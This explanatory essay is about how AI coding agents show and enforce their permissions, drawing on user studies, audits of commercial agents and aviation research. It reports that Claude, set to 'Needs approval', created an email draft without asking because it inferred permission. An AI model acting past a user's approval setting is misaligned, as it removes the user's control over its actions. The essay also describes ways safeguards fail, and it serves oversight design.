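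In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

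The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too wide for these reservations to fully explain. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, which seems too high given these results.

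Phones had a similar problem. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied Android, which then listed an app's permissions when a user installed it. Salerno and colleagues cite Android research of this kind as evidence that people paid limited attention to permissions and understood them poorly. Android's list did describe standing access, so showing people the right information once doesn't solve the problem alone.

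Auto mode reduces the number of decisions people make badly, but it doesn't make the agent's permissions easier to see. A user can read a list of rules, but can't look up how a classifier will judge a command before the agent proposes it.

### What researchers propose and what products offer

For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary from user to user and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Their taxonomy covers three stages of a permission.

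| Stage | Least user control | Most user control |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: how the user states a policy | The user can't state one | The user can write any policy, even as a program |
| Derivation: how the system turns it into internal rules | The system ignores the user's input | The system uses the user's policy exactly as written |
| Enforcement: how the system detects violations | The system relies on the agent to comply | The user judges actions as they arise |

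Six of the proposals let users write permissions in ordinary language. If a model turns "don't email anyone outside the company" into rules, a page that displays only that sentence shows the declared setting, while the rules derived from it stay hidden. Those rules could treat a contractor's address as internal, and the user would have no way to know.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn from the user's decisions but give the user no way to prevent or undo that learning. Commercial agents are generally better at letting users edit permissions, but their controls don't always do what they appear to do.

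| Agent | Control offered | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool action | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to folders | Old sessions kept their access when reopened, despite a warning that suggested otherwise |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | No way to approve actions in advance |
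| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, which required permission in chat mode |
| Codex | Optional review by a model, off by default | Once on, the review covered every tool in the session |

Michael and Roesner reproduced the Claude result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The draft did no harm, since they had asked for it, and Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the request. But "Needs approval" suggests that a person will decide. They found the reason in the browser's console, where the tool call was labeled as not requiring approval. The settings page did not show this, and no setting guaranteed users a prompt every time.

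In Cowork, researchers found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder permanently, so users had to rely on the operating system or uninstall the app. Products like this change quickly and their code is closed, so the details may already be out of date, but a revocation that leaves access in place is a serious fault in any version.

Many of the research systems try to save the user effort, define permissions formally or enforce them predictably, but none fully achieves all three. Few are designed to show the user later what the agent can currently do or how to revoke a permission.

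### A display for a coding agent

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to people misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how it behaves, and failing to predict what comes next. For a coding agent, a permanent status line could show the current mode, a permissions page could explain its effects, and a warning could announce changes.

When a developer is using an agent to fix a billing program, the status line might read "Asks before most commands. Can edit the billing folder. Can change staging. Internet: two hosts." The line describes what the agent can do because a mode's name can mislead, as OpenCode's "Plan" does. It should also show the most serious thing the agent can do without asking, even if that takes up space.

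The permissions page would list every standing permission in plain words, along with who granted it, when they granted it, and when the agent last used it. Each permission would have a revoke button, and after someone used it, the harness would test whether the revocation worked and report the result. The page would also list refusals that remain in force and show whether each covers one command or a whole approach. Boundaries that someone has only stated to the agent belong in a separate list, marked as unenforced.

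When a permission setting changes, the warning should show the old value, the new value, the cause and what the agent can now do that it couldn't before. It should also offer a way to undo the change. If nobody is watching, the harness should pause the agent before it uses wider access that the user didn't grant.

The display has to show the permissions that are actually in force. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel indicated that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open. Norman explains that the light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. A settings file is also an instruction, so a display that copies it would show what the agent's permissions are supposed to be, even if the system isn't applying them.

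| Item | Where the value should come from | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | The running harness | A keystroke or an automatic fallback can change it mid-session |
| Rules in effect | The running harness | It may have skipped, merged or suspended rules in the file |
| Tools available | The running harness | A tool server may have failed to load or added a tool |
| Sandbox and network limits | The running system, confirmed by a recent probe | A limit that is switched on may still not work |
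| Scope of each token | The service that issued it | The file contains the token but not what it authorises |
| What the team intended | The settings or policy file | The page needs it for comparison with the setting in force |
| Who granted a permission | The file's history or an audit log | The running system may hold only the resulting rule |

Claude Code's auto mode shows why it matters where an interface gets its permission information. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule for all Python commands, but Anthropic says it leaves the settings file unchanged. A page that read the file would show the Python rule as active while it was suspended. The rule applies again when the user switches to another mode, so someone who leaves auto mode to supervise the agent more closely could end up with no check on its Python programs. A useful warning would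 read, "You will now approve most commands yourself, but Python will run without asking."

### Objections to the display

A screen that shows every rule would be unreadable, especially for a project like the one with 586 deny rules. Norman considered the same problem in cockpits and doubted that a pilot needs to know the temperature at a jet nozzle rather than whether the engine is healthy. An interface can keep the status line short and put the rest on the page, but someone then has to decide what is serious enough for the line, and may choose wrongly. PocketOS, for example, would probably have left off a token for web domains.

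People also stop noticing a permanent display. The Asiana crew had HOLD displayed in front of them. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes a simulator study in which a Boeing 747 was in a mode that would stop it from descending when planned. Only four of 20 pilots made sure that it was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the displayed mode but did nothing. Some may not have known what its abbreviated name implied, which is another reason for displays to describe effects.

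Highlighting changes might help. Pupil Labs' *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display facilitating pilots’ monitoring performance* describes a simulator test in which green borders drew attention to key information after the autopilot changed mode. Pilots looked at the augmented display more often, for shorter periods. However, Pupil Labs made the eye tracker used in the test, and the 747 study shows that people can look at information without understanding it. Warnings also become routine if they appear too often, so the harness should interrupt only when access widens or when someone other than the user makes a change, and it can record other changes on the page.

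The most serious objection is that a wrong display could be worse than none, because people stop checking for themselves. Let *c* be the chance that a user without a display would find an excess permission by checking. Let *r* be the chance that a user with one reads and understands it, and *m* the chance that the display misses the permission. If the display replaces the user's own checks, it helps only when

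*r*(1 − *m*) > *c*.

If *c* is 20 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent, a display that misses one in five excess permissions would raise detection to 40 per cent, while one that copies the settings file and misses four in five would lower it to 10 per cent. Accuracy therefore matters more than layout, and a vendor that can't read a value reliably should say so.

The display should also make missing values obvious. When the signal guiding the final descent failed in Sarter and Woods' simulator, its indication disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. If the harness can't establish a token's scope, the display should show "scope unknown" in a conspicuous place instead of dropping the token from the list. It should also show when each probe ran and mark the result as stale after a set period.

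### Untested designs

None of the studies cited here compares people using an agent with and without an always-visible display of its permissions. The support for such a display comes from aviation research, what developers say they want, and the poor record of permission prompts. This evidence is enough to justify building one, but it doesn't show that the display will work.

Salerno and colleagues describe the closest experiment, by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved individual actions, some relied on a model's review and some wrote policies in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants who could set standing rules chose "ask" for most of them, so those decisions still came up as prompts. A permissions page with good editing tools could have the same result, although Yan tested ways of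 making decisions, not ways of displaying them.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could split testers at random into two groups, one with the status line and one without, and have the harness widen the agent's access partway through the session. They would record who noticed and who changed their instructions, since noticing is of little use if behaviour stays the same. If 13.6 per cent noticed without the display, as many as refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, about 185 people per group, or 370 in total, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent. Anthropic recruited nearly three times that total to test its prompts. People who notice the display on the first day may overlook it by the thirtieth, so the test would need to run for several weeks, which would be harder.
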